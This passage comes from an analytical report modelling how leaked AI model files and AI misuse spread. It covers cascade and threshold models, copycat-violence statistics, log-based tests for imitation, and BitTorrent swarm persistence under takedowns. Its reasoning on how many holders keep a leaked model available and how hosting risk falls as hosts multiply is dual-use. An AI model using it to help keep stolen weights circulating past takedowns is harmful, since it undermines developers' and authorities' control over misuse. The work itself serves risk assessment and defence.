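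| What people adopted | Adoptions | Starters who led to nobody else | Adoptions by starters or one step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Kindness (posts about kind acts) | 59,000 | 89% | 99% |
| Zync (watching videos together) | 374,000 | 73% | 96% |
| The Secretary Game (online puzzle) | 2,900 | 94% | 97% |
| News links on Twitter | 288,000 | 95% | 98% |
| Video links on Twitter | 1.3 million | 96% | 96% |
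| Friend Sense (quiz about friends' politics) | 2,500 | 84% | 94% |
| Yahoo! Voice (paid internet calls) | 1.8 million | 92% | 94% |

The average cascade had between 1.1 and 1.4 members. If average size is 1/(1 − R), R was between about 0.1 and 0.3, close to the forwarding campaign's.

Goel, Watts and Goldstein found that cascades with more than ten members held less than 10% of adoptions in all seven cases they studied. Most cascades stay small in an epidemic too, but the few large ones can contain most of the infections. The four largest cascades in the study, all on Twitter, went only a few steps deep, and in two of them almost everyone had followed a single user with a very large audience.

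They name some exceptions. Email viruses spread over many generations without anyone's consent, one chain letter went on for hundreds of generations, and survey researchers who pay participants to recruit others routinely get long chains. People who pass on a model file do so deliberately and usually without payment, so the seven cases seem the closer comparison. A criminal who earns money by recruiting others to a fraud method would be more like the paid survey participants.

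### Structural virality

A million people can get something directly from one source or through twenty generations of sharing. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) place real cascades between these extremes by measuring *structural virality*, the average distance between all pairs of members, where each link in the tree counts as one step. The score is 1.75 if one person gives a file to seven others and 3 if eight people pass it along in a single line. The eight-person tree used earlier to define R, in which A passes the file to B, C and D, scores 2.43. A broadcast's score never exceeds 2, however many people it reaches, while a single line of 100 people scores about 34.

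Goel, Anderson and colleagues studied nearly a billion cascades of links to news, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter, from July 2011 to June 2012. The average cascade had 1.3 members, and about 99% of adoptions were by people who started a cascade or were one step from the starter. Only 219,855 cascades, about one in 4,000, had at least 100 members.

Those large cascades took almost every form from a pure broadcast to a branching tree with a score of 34, but most were close to broadcasts. Even among picture and video cascades with 10,000 reposts, the median score was below 3. For petitions it was between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with huge audiences post them. The correlation between a cascade's size and its structure was 0.2 for news and close to zero for the other types of content.

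A simple simulation reproduced much of this, but not the full variety of forms. It gave a few users enormous audiences and set the average number of people each user would infect at about 0.5. A large cascade can therefore happen without an R above 1 in the ordinary sense, though it may still need luck. Goel, Anderson and colleagues add that 1 is no longer a clean dividing line in such a network, because most users are only a few steps from someone with a huge audience.

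For leaks, it matters that the score doesn't depend on which member was the source, a limitation that Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020). A chain in which A gives a file to B, who gives it to C, gets the same score as a broadcast in which B gives it to both A and C. Zhang and colleagues propose adding up each member's average distance to its own descendants, which gives 2.5 for the chain and 1 for the broadcast.

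### Does a popular download host make the epidemic picture wrong?

A public host can serve any number of people directly. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 3 million downloads a month, and nobody who wants it has to get it from another downloader. R for stored files could be zero, meaning no downloader passes the file on, and millions of people would still have it. On this view, it is the wrong question to ask how many initial copies it takes for spread to sustain itself, because the number of copies depends on how long the host offers the file and how many people hear about it.

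The Twitter studies support this picture, and files may fit it even better than links do, because reposting a link takes one click, whereas passing on a large model takes storage and bandwidth. But files may fit less well in another respect, since a re-uploaded file can attract downloads for years, while followers see most posts only briefly.

Those who prefer the epidemic picture can reply that every download is also an initial copy. If R among downloaders were 0.01, 3 million downloads a month would lead to about 30,000 further copies a month, which would barely show on a chart of all copies. If R were even slightly above 1, a broadcast of that size would make a lasting chain practically certain. At R = 1.1 and k = 0.1, 270 independent copies are enough to make it so.

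More importantly, R measured while the host is running may not predict how the model spreads after the host removes it. People have little reason to share a file that anyone can download in a minute. Once the host removes it, those who still want it have to get it from people who already have copies. R may then rise from almost zero to well above 1, or it may stay near zero because no one with a copy makes the effort to share it.

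In a leak, someone who posts the stolen model on a popular site counts as a holder like any other, whereas an official host counts as an outside source. If a thousand people download the model from that post, the first case has caused a thousand new ones. This looks like an enormous R, but it doesn't show whether any of the thousand will pass the file on.

A model can spread both by broadcast from a host and by sharing among users. Broadcast probably accounts for most copies of a popular open-weight model, but whether copying continues without the host depends on sharing among users, which is hard to observe while the host is supplying copies.

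### Data that would tell broadcast and chains apart

A chart of downloads over time would not be enough to distinguish broadcast from person-to-person spread. In Goel, Anderson and colleagues' sample of Twitter cascades, the least and most viral had growth curves of almost the same shape. A steady number of cases would not show that spread sustains itself either, since all 125 cases a month could come from outside.

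The best evidence would be a record of where each person got the file or the idea. A host could give every downloader a slightly different copy, as the newsletter campaign gave everyone a personal link, so that investigators could trace copies that turned up elsewhere. The family trees of models on Hugging Face are only a partial substitute because they miss copies that people share privately.

Without direct records, researchers must infer the links, and the result depends on the method. Goel, Watts and Goldstein credited the earliest contact to adopt in their four inferred cases, while Goel, Anderson and colleagues credited the most recent one when a post named no source. The second rule was right for 79% of reposts with a known source. Posts without a named source made up a quarter of the total, so the estimated overall accuracy was 95%. That assumes the rule works equally well for people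 who name their source and people who don't. But *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) says that nobody has rigorously validated reconstructions based on follower networks.

An interruption in the supply could help show whether cases come from broadcast or from copying, even if no one knows who copied whom. Suppose outside arrivals suddenly halve. With pure broadcast, 125 cases a month fall to 62.5 at once. With an R of 0.6 and a month between generations, they fall to 100, then 85, then 76, and gradually approach 62.5. Attempts to measure imitation in violent crime similarly separate background cases from triggered ones. For a model file, an outage at the host could serve as the test if it lasted long enough for people to start asking one another for copies.

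## When people adopt only after enough others have

In the branching models, each contact has an independent chance of passing something on, but in many human decisions the effect of one contact depends on the others. Someone may ignore three acquaintances who recommend a dubious program and install it when a fourth does. Threshold models describe such decisions by giving each person an adoption threshold, the number or share of others who must adopt first.

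Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish *simple contagion*, where one source can be enough, from *complex contagion*, where a person needs at least two different sources. Repeated exposure to one source is still simple contagion. If each meeting with a sick person carries a 10% risk of infection, ten meetings with that person carry a risk of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In complex contagion, ten recommendations from one friend don't lead a person to adopt, but one each from two friends may be enough.

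### Granovetter's crowd

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. The risk of arrest falls as more people join, so each person joins once enough others have. The number of others a person needs is their threshold, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0, the "instigator", breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

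If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join just one rioter. The riot ends with one participant instead of 100, although the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does.

For a large population, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r takes part in one period, a share F(r) takes part in the next, and participation stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to thresholds that follow a normal distribution with an average of 25%. As he increased the standard deviation, final participation rose slowly to about 6%, then jumped to nearly 100% at a standard deviation of about 12.2 percentage points. The average threshold stayed the same, but more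 people had very low thresholds.

The same method can be used to find how many initial adopters are needed. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points (an invented value), so that fewer than 1% take part if nobody intervenes. If a share s of the population takes part regardless of what others do, participation settles where r = s + (1 − s)F(r). With s at 3%, it stops at about 5.5%, but with s at 4%, everyone joins. In a population of 10,000, 300 committed adopters would therefore lead about 250 others to join, while 400 would lead all 9,600 others to join. In a branching process with R below 1, by contrast, a third more initial copies would produce about a third more copies in total.

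Such sharp jumps depend partly on everyone following their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people make mistakes, on average about 3% of the time. Mistakes are most likely close to the threshold, so a gap of one person hardly matters. Someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter still joins with a probability of about 45% in each period.

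They also simulated groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical standard deviation. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. When people occasionally made mistakes, all the groups reached nearly full participation within about 25 periods. Groups of 1,000 needed only about 10 periods, while groups of ten remained hard to predict. In a large online community, then, a missing instigator may only delay a cascade. Occasional mistakes are much less likely to start one if nearly everyone has a high threshold.

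### Watts's condition for a global cascade

Most people see what their own contacts do, not what a whole crowd does. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, therefore defines the threshold as a share of a person's contacts. One adopter among k contacts is a share of 1/k, so a single adopter can persuade only people whose threshold is 1/k or lower. Watts calls these people *vulnerable*. In a large random network, two contacts of the same person rarely know each other, so hardly anyone has two adopting contacts at first, and early spread depends entirely on vulnerable people. One adopter can start a cascade that reaches a substantial share of the network if

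Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > z,

where pₖ is the share of people who have k contacts, ρₖ is the share of those people who are vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts.

If everyone has four contacts, the condition becomes 12ρ > 4, so more than a third of people must be vulnerable. This is the same as requiring R to exceed 1, because a new adopter has three contacts left to persuade (the fourth persuaded them) and persuades 3ρ of them on average.

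If everyone's threshold is 25% or less, one adopter among a person's four contacts is enough to persuade them. R is then 3, and a single adopter brings in everyone connected to the network. If everyone's threshold is 30%, a single adopter persuades nobody. If half the population has a threshold of 25% and the other half 30%, R is 1.5. The chain through each of the first adopter's contacts then has a 0.618 probability of dying out, by the same equation as in the coin example. The probability that all four die out is 0.618⁴, or about 15%, so one adopter has about an 85% chance of starting a global cascade. People with the higher threshold join later, once two of their contacts have adopted.

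A threshold of 30% blocks a single adopter but not a large enough group. Suppose everyone needs two adopting contacts out of four, and that a share s of the population, scattered at random, adopts at the start. Let a be the chance that a given contact of someone who hasn't adopted has done so. The contact was either an initial adopter or has at least two adopters among their three other contacts, so

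a = s + (1 − s)(3a² − 2a³).

If s, the share of people who adopt initially, is below one ninth, this equation has a solution at which spread stops early. With 10% initial adopters, about 22% of people end up adopting, but with 12%, everyone does. The number of initial adopters needed for everyone to adopt therefore grows in proportion to the population, from more than 1,000 in a network of 9,000 people to more than 100,000 in a network of 900,000. In the branching process with R = 1.5 and k = 0.1, by contrast, 66 initial copies gave a 99% chance of survival in any large population.

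People with more contacts can also be harder to persuade, because each adopter is a smaller share of those contacts. When Watts simulated networks just inside the limit where cascades remain possible, only one of 1,000 attempts spread widely, and it reached the whole network. The network would have looked safe to anyone who saw only the other 999 attempts.

### Why clustered ties can help

Sociologists have long valued acquaintances who link distant social circles, because news and diseases can cross between them through a single link. Centola and Macy argue that these long ties can hinder the spread of behaviour that needs reinforcement from several people.

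Suppose people are arranged in a large ring, each has ties to the two nearest people on either side, and each adopts a behaviour only after two contacts have. If persons 1 and 2 adopt, person 3 knows both and adopts as well. Person 4 knows 2 and 3 and adopts next, and the behaviour continues around the ring because neighbours share contacts. If person 1 also has a tie to person 500, that tie alone is not enough for person 500 to adopt, because it provides only one adopting contact.

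To cross the ring, the behaviour needs three ties between the same two neighbourhoods. One person on the far side adopts through two of these ties, and the third helps that person persuade a neighbour. Centola and Macy call this bundle a *wide bridge*. Moving local ties across the ring to create one can also stop the local spread. When everyone has four contacts and needs two of them to adopt, removing a single tie blocks the behaviour at that point. People with more contacts can lose some without this happening. *Complex contagions* (2022) notes that wide bridges also form between distant groups on social media.

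*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) challenges Centola and Macy's conclusion. If people sometimes adopt before reaching their threshold, long ties speed up the spread, and adding them helps more than linking people who already share a contact. Which conclusion applies therefore depends on how often people act on the word of a single source. People probably do this more often when downloading a free file than when committing a fraud that could send them to prison.

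### A committed minority of about a quarter

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested critical mass in an online experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They placed 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random and asked both to name a pictured face. They earned 10 cents if they chose the same name and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though their total could not fall below zero. Every group soon settled on one name.

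Confederates of the researchers then began using a different name, such as "Mary", and never gave it up. In five groups they made up at most 21% of the members, and by the end only 6% of the other members on average were using the new name. In the other five groups they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members switched each time. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

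A simple model explains how a quarter of a group can win over the rest. In the model, people use the name they have heard most often in their last 12 interactions. If 25% of partners say "Mary", about 1.4% of people will by chance have heard it at least seven times out of 12, compared with about 0.5% if only 21% say it. Those people then start saying "Mary" too, which makes others more likely to hear it often enough to switch. In simulations of 1,000 people over a long period, the tipping point was 24.2%.

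In Centola and colleagues' simulations, that share rose to about 40% when people remembered 100 interactions instead of 12, and fell below 10% when they liked the new option twice as much as the old one. Someone with that preference switches after meeting the new option in just over a third of recent interactions, rather than half. A misuse that people find profitable might therefore need a much smaller minority than an arbitrary name does.

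The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but much weaker evidence about where they lie in other settings. It had only ten small groups and tested nothing between 21% and 25%. Participants had no moral or legal reason to reject a name, and they were paid to agree with their partners. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be universal. The result seems most relevant to conventions that people benefit from sharing, such as what members of a forum consider acceptable to post. It provides little evidence about someone who can profit from a misuse without anyone else's agreement.

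### Slow growth before a take-off

How a cascade grows over time could offer some warning. In the preprint *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions*, Sharma and Singh (2026) simulated cascades on networks of 1,000 people, a few of whom had many contacts. A person's chance of adopting depended on how well the idea suited them, what their contacts did and how many people had adopted overall. Most cascades ended early, but some reached a large part of the network. The large ones grew slowly at first, then accelerated sharply once they reached well-connected people.

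Giving more weight to contacts made large cascades less common, because ideas stayed within small neighbourhoods. Giving more weight to overall adoption also made them less common. Sharma and Singh suggest that early growth could show that a take-off is coming, but they didn't test any forecasts.

Their simulated people can also adopt after hearing from one contact, so these are not strictly complex contagions by Centola and Macy's definition. The researchers found many small cascades and very few large ones in data from two product-review sites. They inferred these cascades by assuming that anyone who rated a product after someone they trusted had rated it was imitating that person. This assumption may overstate imitation, as may the inferred links in the Twitter studies.

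### Trusting, hosting and misusing a model

Nobody appears to have measured adoption thresholds for leaked models, but they plausibly matter for several decisions.

Users have to decide whether to trust a file, since a stranger's upload may be fake or contain malicious code. A cautious user may wait until several people say that it works. Credibility is one of the reasons Centola and Macy give for complex contagion. Three independent users should reassure such a person more than ten posts from one account. But one person can pose as many online, and people who rely on download counters may believe that their threshold has been met when hardly anyone has used the file, as may have happened with the fake OpenAI repository described earlier.

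Hosting a leaked model resembles joining a riot if the authorities can act against only some of the hosts, because each host's risk falls as more people join. Suppose the authorities can pursue five hosts a year (an invented number), chosen at random. With ten hosts, each faces a 50% risk, but with 100 the risk is 5%. Someone willing to accept a risk of at most 5% would wait until 99 others were hosting. If some hosts stop, the risk to the rest rises, which can lead more of them to stop.

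A person may also hesitate to misuse a model until doing so seems normal. Here the share of people doing it may matter more than the number, because those who don't take part may disapprove openly. Twenty-five people are a quarter of a forum with 100 members but 0.25% of one with 10,000, so they could make a misuse seem normal in a small private group and have no visible effect on a large public site.

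Preventing a critical mass doesn't stop someone whose threshold is zero. Granovetter's instigator breaks the window in both crowds. If one person in 100,000 would use a model for a particular attack without any encouragement (again an invented number), a million people with access would include about ten such actors, even if R for that misuse were zero. Just one of them could do great harm if the attack were serious enough. Their number depends on how many people have access, not on whether others join in.

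### Where the initial adopters are

The ring now has 1,000 people, each of whom has four contacts and adopts once two of them have. If two people side by side adopt first, adoption eventually spreads to all 1,000. If 200 people adopt first instead, one at every fifth place around the ring, nobody follows, because each of the other 800 has only one contact who has adopted. One more adopter anywhere would eventually lead everyone to adopt.

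On a random network with the same number of contacts and the same threshold, even two adopters who know each other would probably fail to start the spread, because they are unlikely to have a contact in common. Scattered adopters would need to make up more than a ninth of the population. So in populations of the same size with the same threshold, the number of adopters needed can range from two to more than a hundred, depending on who knows whom and where the adopters start.

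Starting with well-connected people can also help. Watts found that they are much more likely than others to set off a cascade where the number of contacts varies widely from person to person, but have little advantage where most people have a similar number. Even a well-connected adopter needs receptive contacts, and Watts notes that success may depend less on the innovators than on the early adopters around them.

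When each contact has an independent chance of passing on a file, the file is usually more likely to survive if its users are scattered across many forums. When people adopt only after several others have, twelve users on one forum may persuade the other members, but may persuade nobody if they are spread over twelve forums. Grouping them still carries a risk, because a moderator who closes that one forum in time can stop all twelve.

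## Whether one misuse leads to another

People can imitate a misuse without passing on a model file, so misuse needs its own reproduction number, counted in attempts. For one attempt to lead to others, it usually has to succeed, someone has to publish an account of the success, and some readers have to try the same thing. R is then the product of three numbers:

R = s × c × m,

where s is the share of attempts that succeed, c is the share of successes that someone publishes, and m is the average number of new attempts that each publication prompts.

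### From one attempt to the next

Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that people publish 5% of successes and that each publication prompts 400 attempts. If 2% of attempts succeed, R is 0.02 × 0.05 × 400 = 0.4, and the misuse dies out. At a success rate of 5%, R is 1, and at 10% it is 2. A more capable model could therefore raise R above 1 even if no more people wanted to try the misuse.

Even at R = 2, most attempts lead nowhere. One attempt in ten succeeds and someone publishes one success in twenty, so only one attempt in 200 prompts any others. The extinction probability solves

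q = 0.995 + 0.005q⁴⁰⁰,

which gives q = 0.996. By the earlier formula, ln 0.01/ln q, it takes about 1,150 initial attempts for a 99% chance that the misuse survives. With the same R of 2, a Poisson distribution needed only 3 initial cases, and a negative binomial distribution with k = 0.1 needed 40.

Most of the 1,150 attempts are needed only to get the first few publications. Each publication prompts 400 attempts, which lead on average to two new publications. R is still 2 if we count publications instead of attempts, because it is the product of the same three numbers, but the number of new publications per publication roughly follows a Poisson distribution. A single publication therefore has about an 80% chance of starting a lasting chain, and three together have about a 99% chance. Published successes would therefore be a better early sign of spread than the number of attempts.

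A publication can cause a surge in attempts even when the misuse is dying out. At a success rate of 2%, each attempt leads to an average of 0.4 more, so a publication that directly prompts 400 attempts results in about 670 in all (400/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 667).

Calculating R also requires the success rate of people who follow a published account, which may be much higher than that of people who work alone. Suppose lone inventors succeed 2% of the time and copiers 10%. A developer who measured only the inventors would calculate an R of 0.4, although R among copiers is 2. Because inventors so rarely succeed, it would take about 5,800 initial attempts by them to make the misuse 99% likely to survive, but copiers could then sustain it on their own. But copiers may be less likely to publish, since their success is no longer news. If they published 1% of their successes instead of 5%, R would be back at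 0.4.

### Self-exciting processes

To estimate s, c and m separately, researchers need to know about failures and unpublished successes, which outsiders rarely see. Often they have only the dates of known incidents. They can then look for bunching in time with a *self-exciting process*, also called a *Hawkes process* after Hawkes, who defined it in 1971. The rate of incidents at time t is

λ(t) = μ + φ(t − t₁) + φ(t − t₂) + …,

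where t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of earlier incidents. The *background rate* μ covers incidents that no earlier one caused. Each incident adds φ, a temporary increase in the rate. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) notes that μ can also vary over time, to allow for seasons and long-term trends.

The total area under φ is the *branching ratio*, which equals R, the average number of incidents that one incident directly triggers. As Reinhart's *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) explains, each background incident can start its own branching process. The background incidents are outside arrivals, so if R is below 1 and μ is constant, the total rate settles at μ/(1 − R), as before. In that case, R also equals the share of all incidents that earlier ones triggered, as Filimonov and Sornette's *Apparent criticality and calibration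 issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) points out.

Researchers fit the model by finding the background rate, the branching ratio and the speed of fading that make the observed dates most probable. They don't need to know which incident caused which, so they can use the method when nobody can trace influence directly. But without that knowledge, the result depends heavily on their assumptions about the background.

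### Estimates for mass killings and school shootings

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to US data in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015). The data covered 232 mass killings (incidents with at least four people killed) from 2006 to 2013 and 188 school shootings from 1998 to 2013. They estimated that each mass killing with firearms led to 0.30 new ones (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56) and each school shooting to 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42). In the abstract they put "at least" before both estimates, but the confidence intervals include lower values.

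In both cases the increase in risk lasted about 13 days on average. The risk fades gradually in the fitted model, and 37% of the triggered incidents come later than that, although The Trace (2023) describes the increase as lasting "up to 13 days". The increase is modest. Across all 232 mass killings, each killing triggered an estimated 0.28 new incidents, and the increase in risk lasted an average of 13.3 days. These estimates imply a rate of about one killing every 17 or 18 days when no recent killing is raising the risk, and about one every 13 days immediately after a killing.

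Towers and colleagues found no link between how close incidents were in time and how close they were in space, as one would expect if national news spread the influence. But they didn't test the role of news, and they say their analysis tests only for patterns in time, whatever the cause.

They found no significant contagion in shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggest that such shootings may be too common to cause a sensation. But the estimate for these shootings was also 0.28, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.62, so they may be just as contagious as mass killings or not contagious at all.

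Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, used the same 232 incidents and found no evidence of short-term contagion. They compared the clusters in the data with clusters in 500 simulations with random dates, counting the killings that came within 14 days of the previous one. In a reply, *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) argue that this method could hardly have detected the effect. The share of killings within 14 days of the previous one should be about 69% with random dates and 71% under the contagion model. The difference is small because the contagion model produces an excess of killings in the first week and a shortage in the second.

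The reply gives good reasons to think the 14-day count is too crude. In its analysis, the contagion model also fits the gaps between killings better than random dates do, but part of the better fit may come from the model's background rate, which follows long-term trends, while Lankford and Tomek's rate is constant. The comparison in the 2015 paper was fairer because both models had the same changing background rate, and the contagion model still fit better (p = 0.004 for all mass killings).

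Other researchers have found little or no contagion. King and Jacobson (2017), in *Random Acts of Violence?*, examined 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016 and found that those within one category, such as family killings or public killings, appeared to occur at random. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, review earlier work and report that Hornberger, King and Jacobson found no prominent contagion in public mass killings but some evidence of a subtle effect. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, reports that Fox and colleagues studied news coverage directly and found that shootings increase coverage, but coverage has little detectable effect on shootings in the short term.

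By contrast, Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, got much higher estimates than Towers and colleagues. They didn't assume that the increase in risk fades exponentially, and let the data determine its shape. They applied the method to four lists of shootings:

| List | Incidents | New incidents per incident | Of these, within 14 days |
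|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Mother Jones, 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

An R of 0.46 means the average cascade has fewer than two members, and an R of 0.90 means it has ten. The lists include different incidents, so the choice of definition may matter as much as the attackers' behaviour. Timing also differs between them. In the Gun Violence Archive, 90% of the triggered incidents come within two weeks, but in the Mother Jones list, 98% come later.

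None of these four values could have come out above 1. Boyd and Molyneux in effect average over every incident on a list, which hides growth just as averaging over a whole family tree of copies does. So these results aren't evidence that R is below 1.

### Shared causes

Two burglaries on one street in a month may share a cause, rather than one leading to the other. Criminologists call it *flagging* when a lasting feature of a place attracts crime and *boosting* when one crime raises the risk of the next. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, use simulations to show that researchers who leave out lasting risk factors can overestimate boosting, while those who leave out boosting misjudge the risk factors. They recommend estimating both together, but warn that the results are still hard to interpret if some risk factors are unknown.

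The same problem arises when the background rate changes over time. Filimonov and Sornette fitted Hawkes models to random events that did not influence one another but whose rate shifted between periods. The fitted branching ratio was close to 1, although the true value was 0.

A rise in independent misuse can look like imitation. Suppose people attempt a certain fraud independently, on average 10 times a month for half a year and then, after a better model comes out, 50 times a month for the next half year. The monthly counts have a mean of 30 and a variance of about 430, of which 30 comes from chance and 400 from the change in rate. In a self-exciting process with a constant background rate and imitators who act within days, the variance of the monthly counts is 1/(1 − R)² times the mean. Using this formula to estimate R would give 0.74, even though nobody had copied anyone.

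Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant background rate, but acknowledge that this may be too simple for the Mother Jones list, where 40% of the incidents fall in the last five of 21 years. They attribute their high estimates to slow contagion that an exponential curve misses. A rising background rate would also look like contagion over long delays, and their method can't distinguish the two.

There is a similar warning sign in Diouane and Silver's study of 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024, which asked whether an attacker's death or survival influenced what happened to later attackers. For the whole period, they estimated that each attack whose perpetrator survived triggered an average of 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene, after an average delay of about 20 days. When they split the data at 2000, the estimate was 0.10 for the earlier period and 0.25 for the later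 one, with average delays of two and four days. A true average for the whole period should lie between those two estimates, but 0.34 is above both. Attacks in which the perpetrator died became nearly three times as frequent after 2000, and fitting a model with one background rate can make such an increase look like triggering. Diouane and Silver's own test showed that the single model fitted these attacks poorly over the whole period.

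A Hawkes model may also miss real imitation. Filimonov and Sornette note that incidents from before the data begins may have triggered some of the recorded ones, which the model then counts as background. Slow imitation is even harder to detect. Diouane and Silver cite research by Lankford and Silva on mass shooters who took an earlier attacker as a role model. Nearly 80% of them attacked more than a year after the role model did, and the average gap was about eight years. A model in which influence fades within weeks would treat almost all of these attacks as independent, so R could be higher than the model's estimate.

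Repeated acts by one person can also look like imitation. Burglars may return to areas they know, which makes burglaries cluster even when no burglar copies another. In the invented leak at the beginning, 100 people made 30 attempts each. If we treated each person's later attempts as offspring of the first, the average cascade would have 30 members and R would be 1 − 1/30, or about 0.97. But nobody would have learned from anybody else, and misuse would stop when those 100 people stopped. Measuring imitation therefore requires counting new people rather than new attempts.

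### How close the comparison with AI misuse is

Mass killings are rare and extreme, so their R may be a poor guide to R for fraud or fake images. Mohiyeddini cites the criminologist Surette's conclusion that copycat crime is more common when offenders want property or some other practical gain, because media can supply usable instructions, and rarer in violence that expresses an emotion, because few people have the motivation. If the same holds for AI misuse, R could be higher for profitable fraud than the estimates for killings, but this is only an analogy and doesn't provide an estimate of R.

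Imitation is best established for suicide. Mohiyeddini cites a meta-analysis in which suicides rose by about 13% in the one to two months after reports of a celebrity's suicide. This increase can't be converted into an R without knowing how many deaths received such coverage, since a report about one famous person can influence a whole country while most deaths get no publicity. The finding does support treating publication as a separate step, as the formula for misuse does.

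### What would identify imitation in AI misuse

Similar attempts may cluster because many people are following the same published description, using the same program without having read anything, or inventing the method independently after a new model made an old idea practical for everyone at once. Each cause calls for a different response. Removing the description has little effect if a program already contains the method, and withdrawing the program has little effect if people can work out the method themselves.

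The counts of misuse described so far don't distinguish between these explanations. Neither 10a Labs' count of malicious applications nor the scan of models' standing instructions shows where anyone got the idea. A company's count of banned accounts depends on what it detects and chooses to disclose, so the count could double because detection improved, even if misuse stayed the same.

Similarity between two attempts is also weak evidence that one led to the other. Mohiyeddini illustrates this with the trial of Andrea Yates, a Texas woman with a long history of psychosis who killed her children in 2001. An expert witness testified that a television drama had shown a similar case shortly before the killings, and the prosecution suggested that Yates had copied it. No such episode existed, and an appeals court overturned her conviction. Mohiyeddini proposes a stricter test, which requires a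 dated change after someone encounters a story. The change must involve details specific to that story, and the person's earlier state must not readily explain it.

The company that runs a closed model could apply a version of this test to its logs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it normally sees 150 attempts of a certain kind a week, but sees 500 in the week after someone publishes an account. In 300 of them, the prompt repeats an unusual spelling mistake from the account that had not appeared in the logs before. Those 300 almost certainly trace back to the account in some way. The other 200 are 50 more than usual, and those extra 50 may also be imitation. Imitation may therefore explain 300 to 350 attempts, and the other 150 to 200 would probably have happened anyway.

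The company would still have to check whether a program had copied the text, including the mistake. If one had, most of the 300 people may have used the program without knowing that the account existed. The company would also have to search its older logs as carefully as the new ones. If staff began looking for this kind of misuse only after they read the account, better detection alone could make it seem to increase.

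The 300 attempts give a value for m, the number of attempts that a publication prompts. To estimate R, the company would also need to know how many of those attempts succeeded and led to a new published account. It can estimate the number of successes, but it can't easily tell who then published an account, because that happens on other people's websites. Investigators could trace the attempts that followed from each new account if it introduced its own distinctive wording, but if people repeated the original text, investigators couldn't tell a long chain of misuse from many attempts prompted by one popular post.

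Comparing published weaknesses with unpublished ones would provide stronger evidence. Suppose a company learns of many similar weaknesses in its model and fixes each one after a month, but outsiders publish only half of them before they are fixed. If attempts to exploit the published weaknesses rose and attempts on the others didn't, publication would be the likely cause, unless people had chosen to publish the weaknesses easiest to exploit. Developers can't make either comparison for open-weight models running on private machines, because they have no logs of what users do.

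## How many holders keep a file available, and what takedowns change

A file can stay available even when R is far below 1. The number of holders needed depends on how long each one stays, whether new ones replace those who leave, and whether a single event could remove them all.

### How a BitTorrent swarm works

BitTorrent is a system in which people who download a file also upload it to one another. The software splits the file into blocks, and each downloader starts passing on blocks before the rest have arrived. The people sharing a file at a given time are its *swarm*, and a *seeder* is a member who has the complete file and uploads it.

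A swarm can hold a whole file even when no single member does. If one member has blocks 1 and 2 of a four-block file, another has 2 and 3, and a third has only block 4, they can all complete the file by swapping. If the third leaves before passing on block 4, nobody can finish. BitTorrent reduces this risk by having members first request the blocks that are rarest among the members they are connected to.

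*Estimating Self-Sustainability in Peer-to-Peer Swarming Systems* (Menasché, Rocha and colleagues, 2010) calculates how often a swarm could manage without its publisher, who is always online with a complete copy of the file. A swarm is self-sustaining when its members, excluding the publisher, together hold every block of the file. Its *self-sustainability*, A, is the share of time this is true.

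In their model, downloaders arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). Each downloads the blocks, then may stay for a while as a seeder. The average number of seeders, m, is the arrival rate multiplied by the average seeding time. If two people a day complete the file and each seeds it for three days on average, m is 6. The actual number varies around m, and the chance of having no seeders at a given moment is exp(−m).

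The swarm is missing a block only if there are no seeders and the downloaders don't jointly hold the file. Therefore

A = 1 − (1 − A₀) exp(−m),

where A₀ is what the self-sustainability would be if everyone left as soon as they finished. If A₀ is 50% and m is 3, for example, A is 97.5%. Even if the downloaders contribute nothing, so that A₀ is zero, seeders alone give 95% at m = 3, 99% at m = 4.6 and 99.9% at m = 6.9. Each additional 2.3 seeders cut the remaining gap to a tenth.

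It takes more people if nobody stays to seed. A downloader has about half the blocks on average, so with n downloaders online on average, the chance that none of them has a particular block is about exp(−n/2). A file of B blocks is then missing about B exp(−n/2) of them on average. Setting this equal to 1 − A gives roughly

n = 2 ln(B/(1 − A)),

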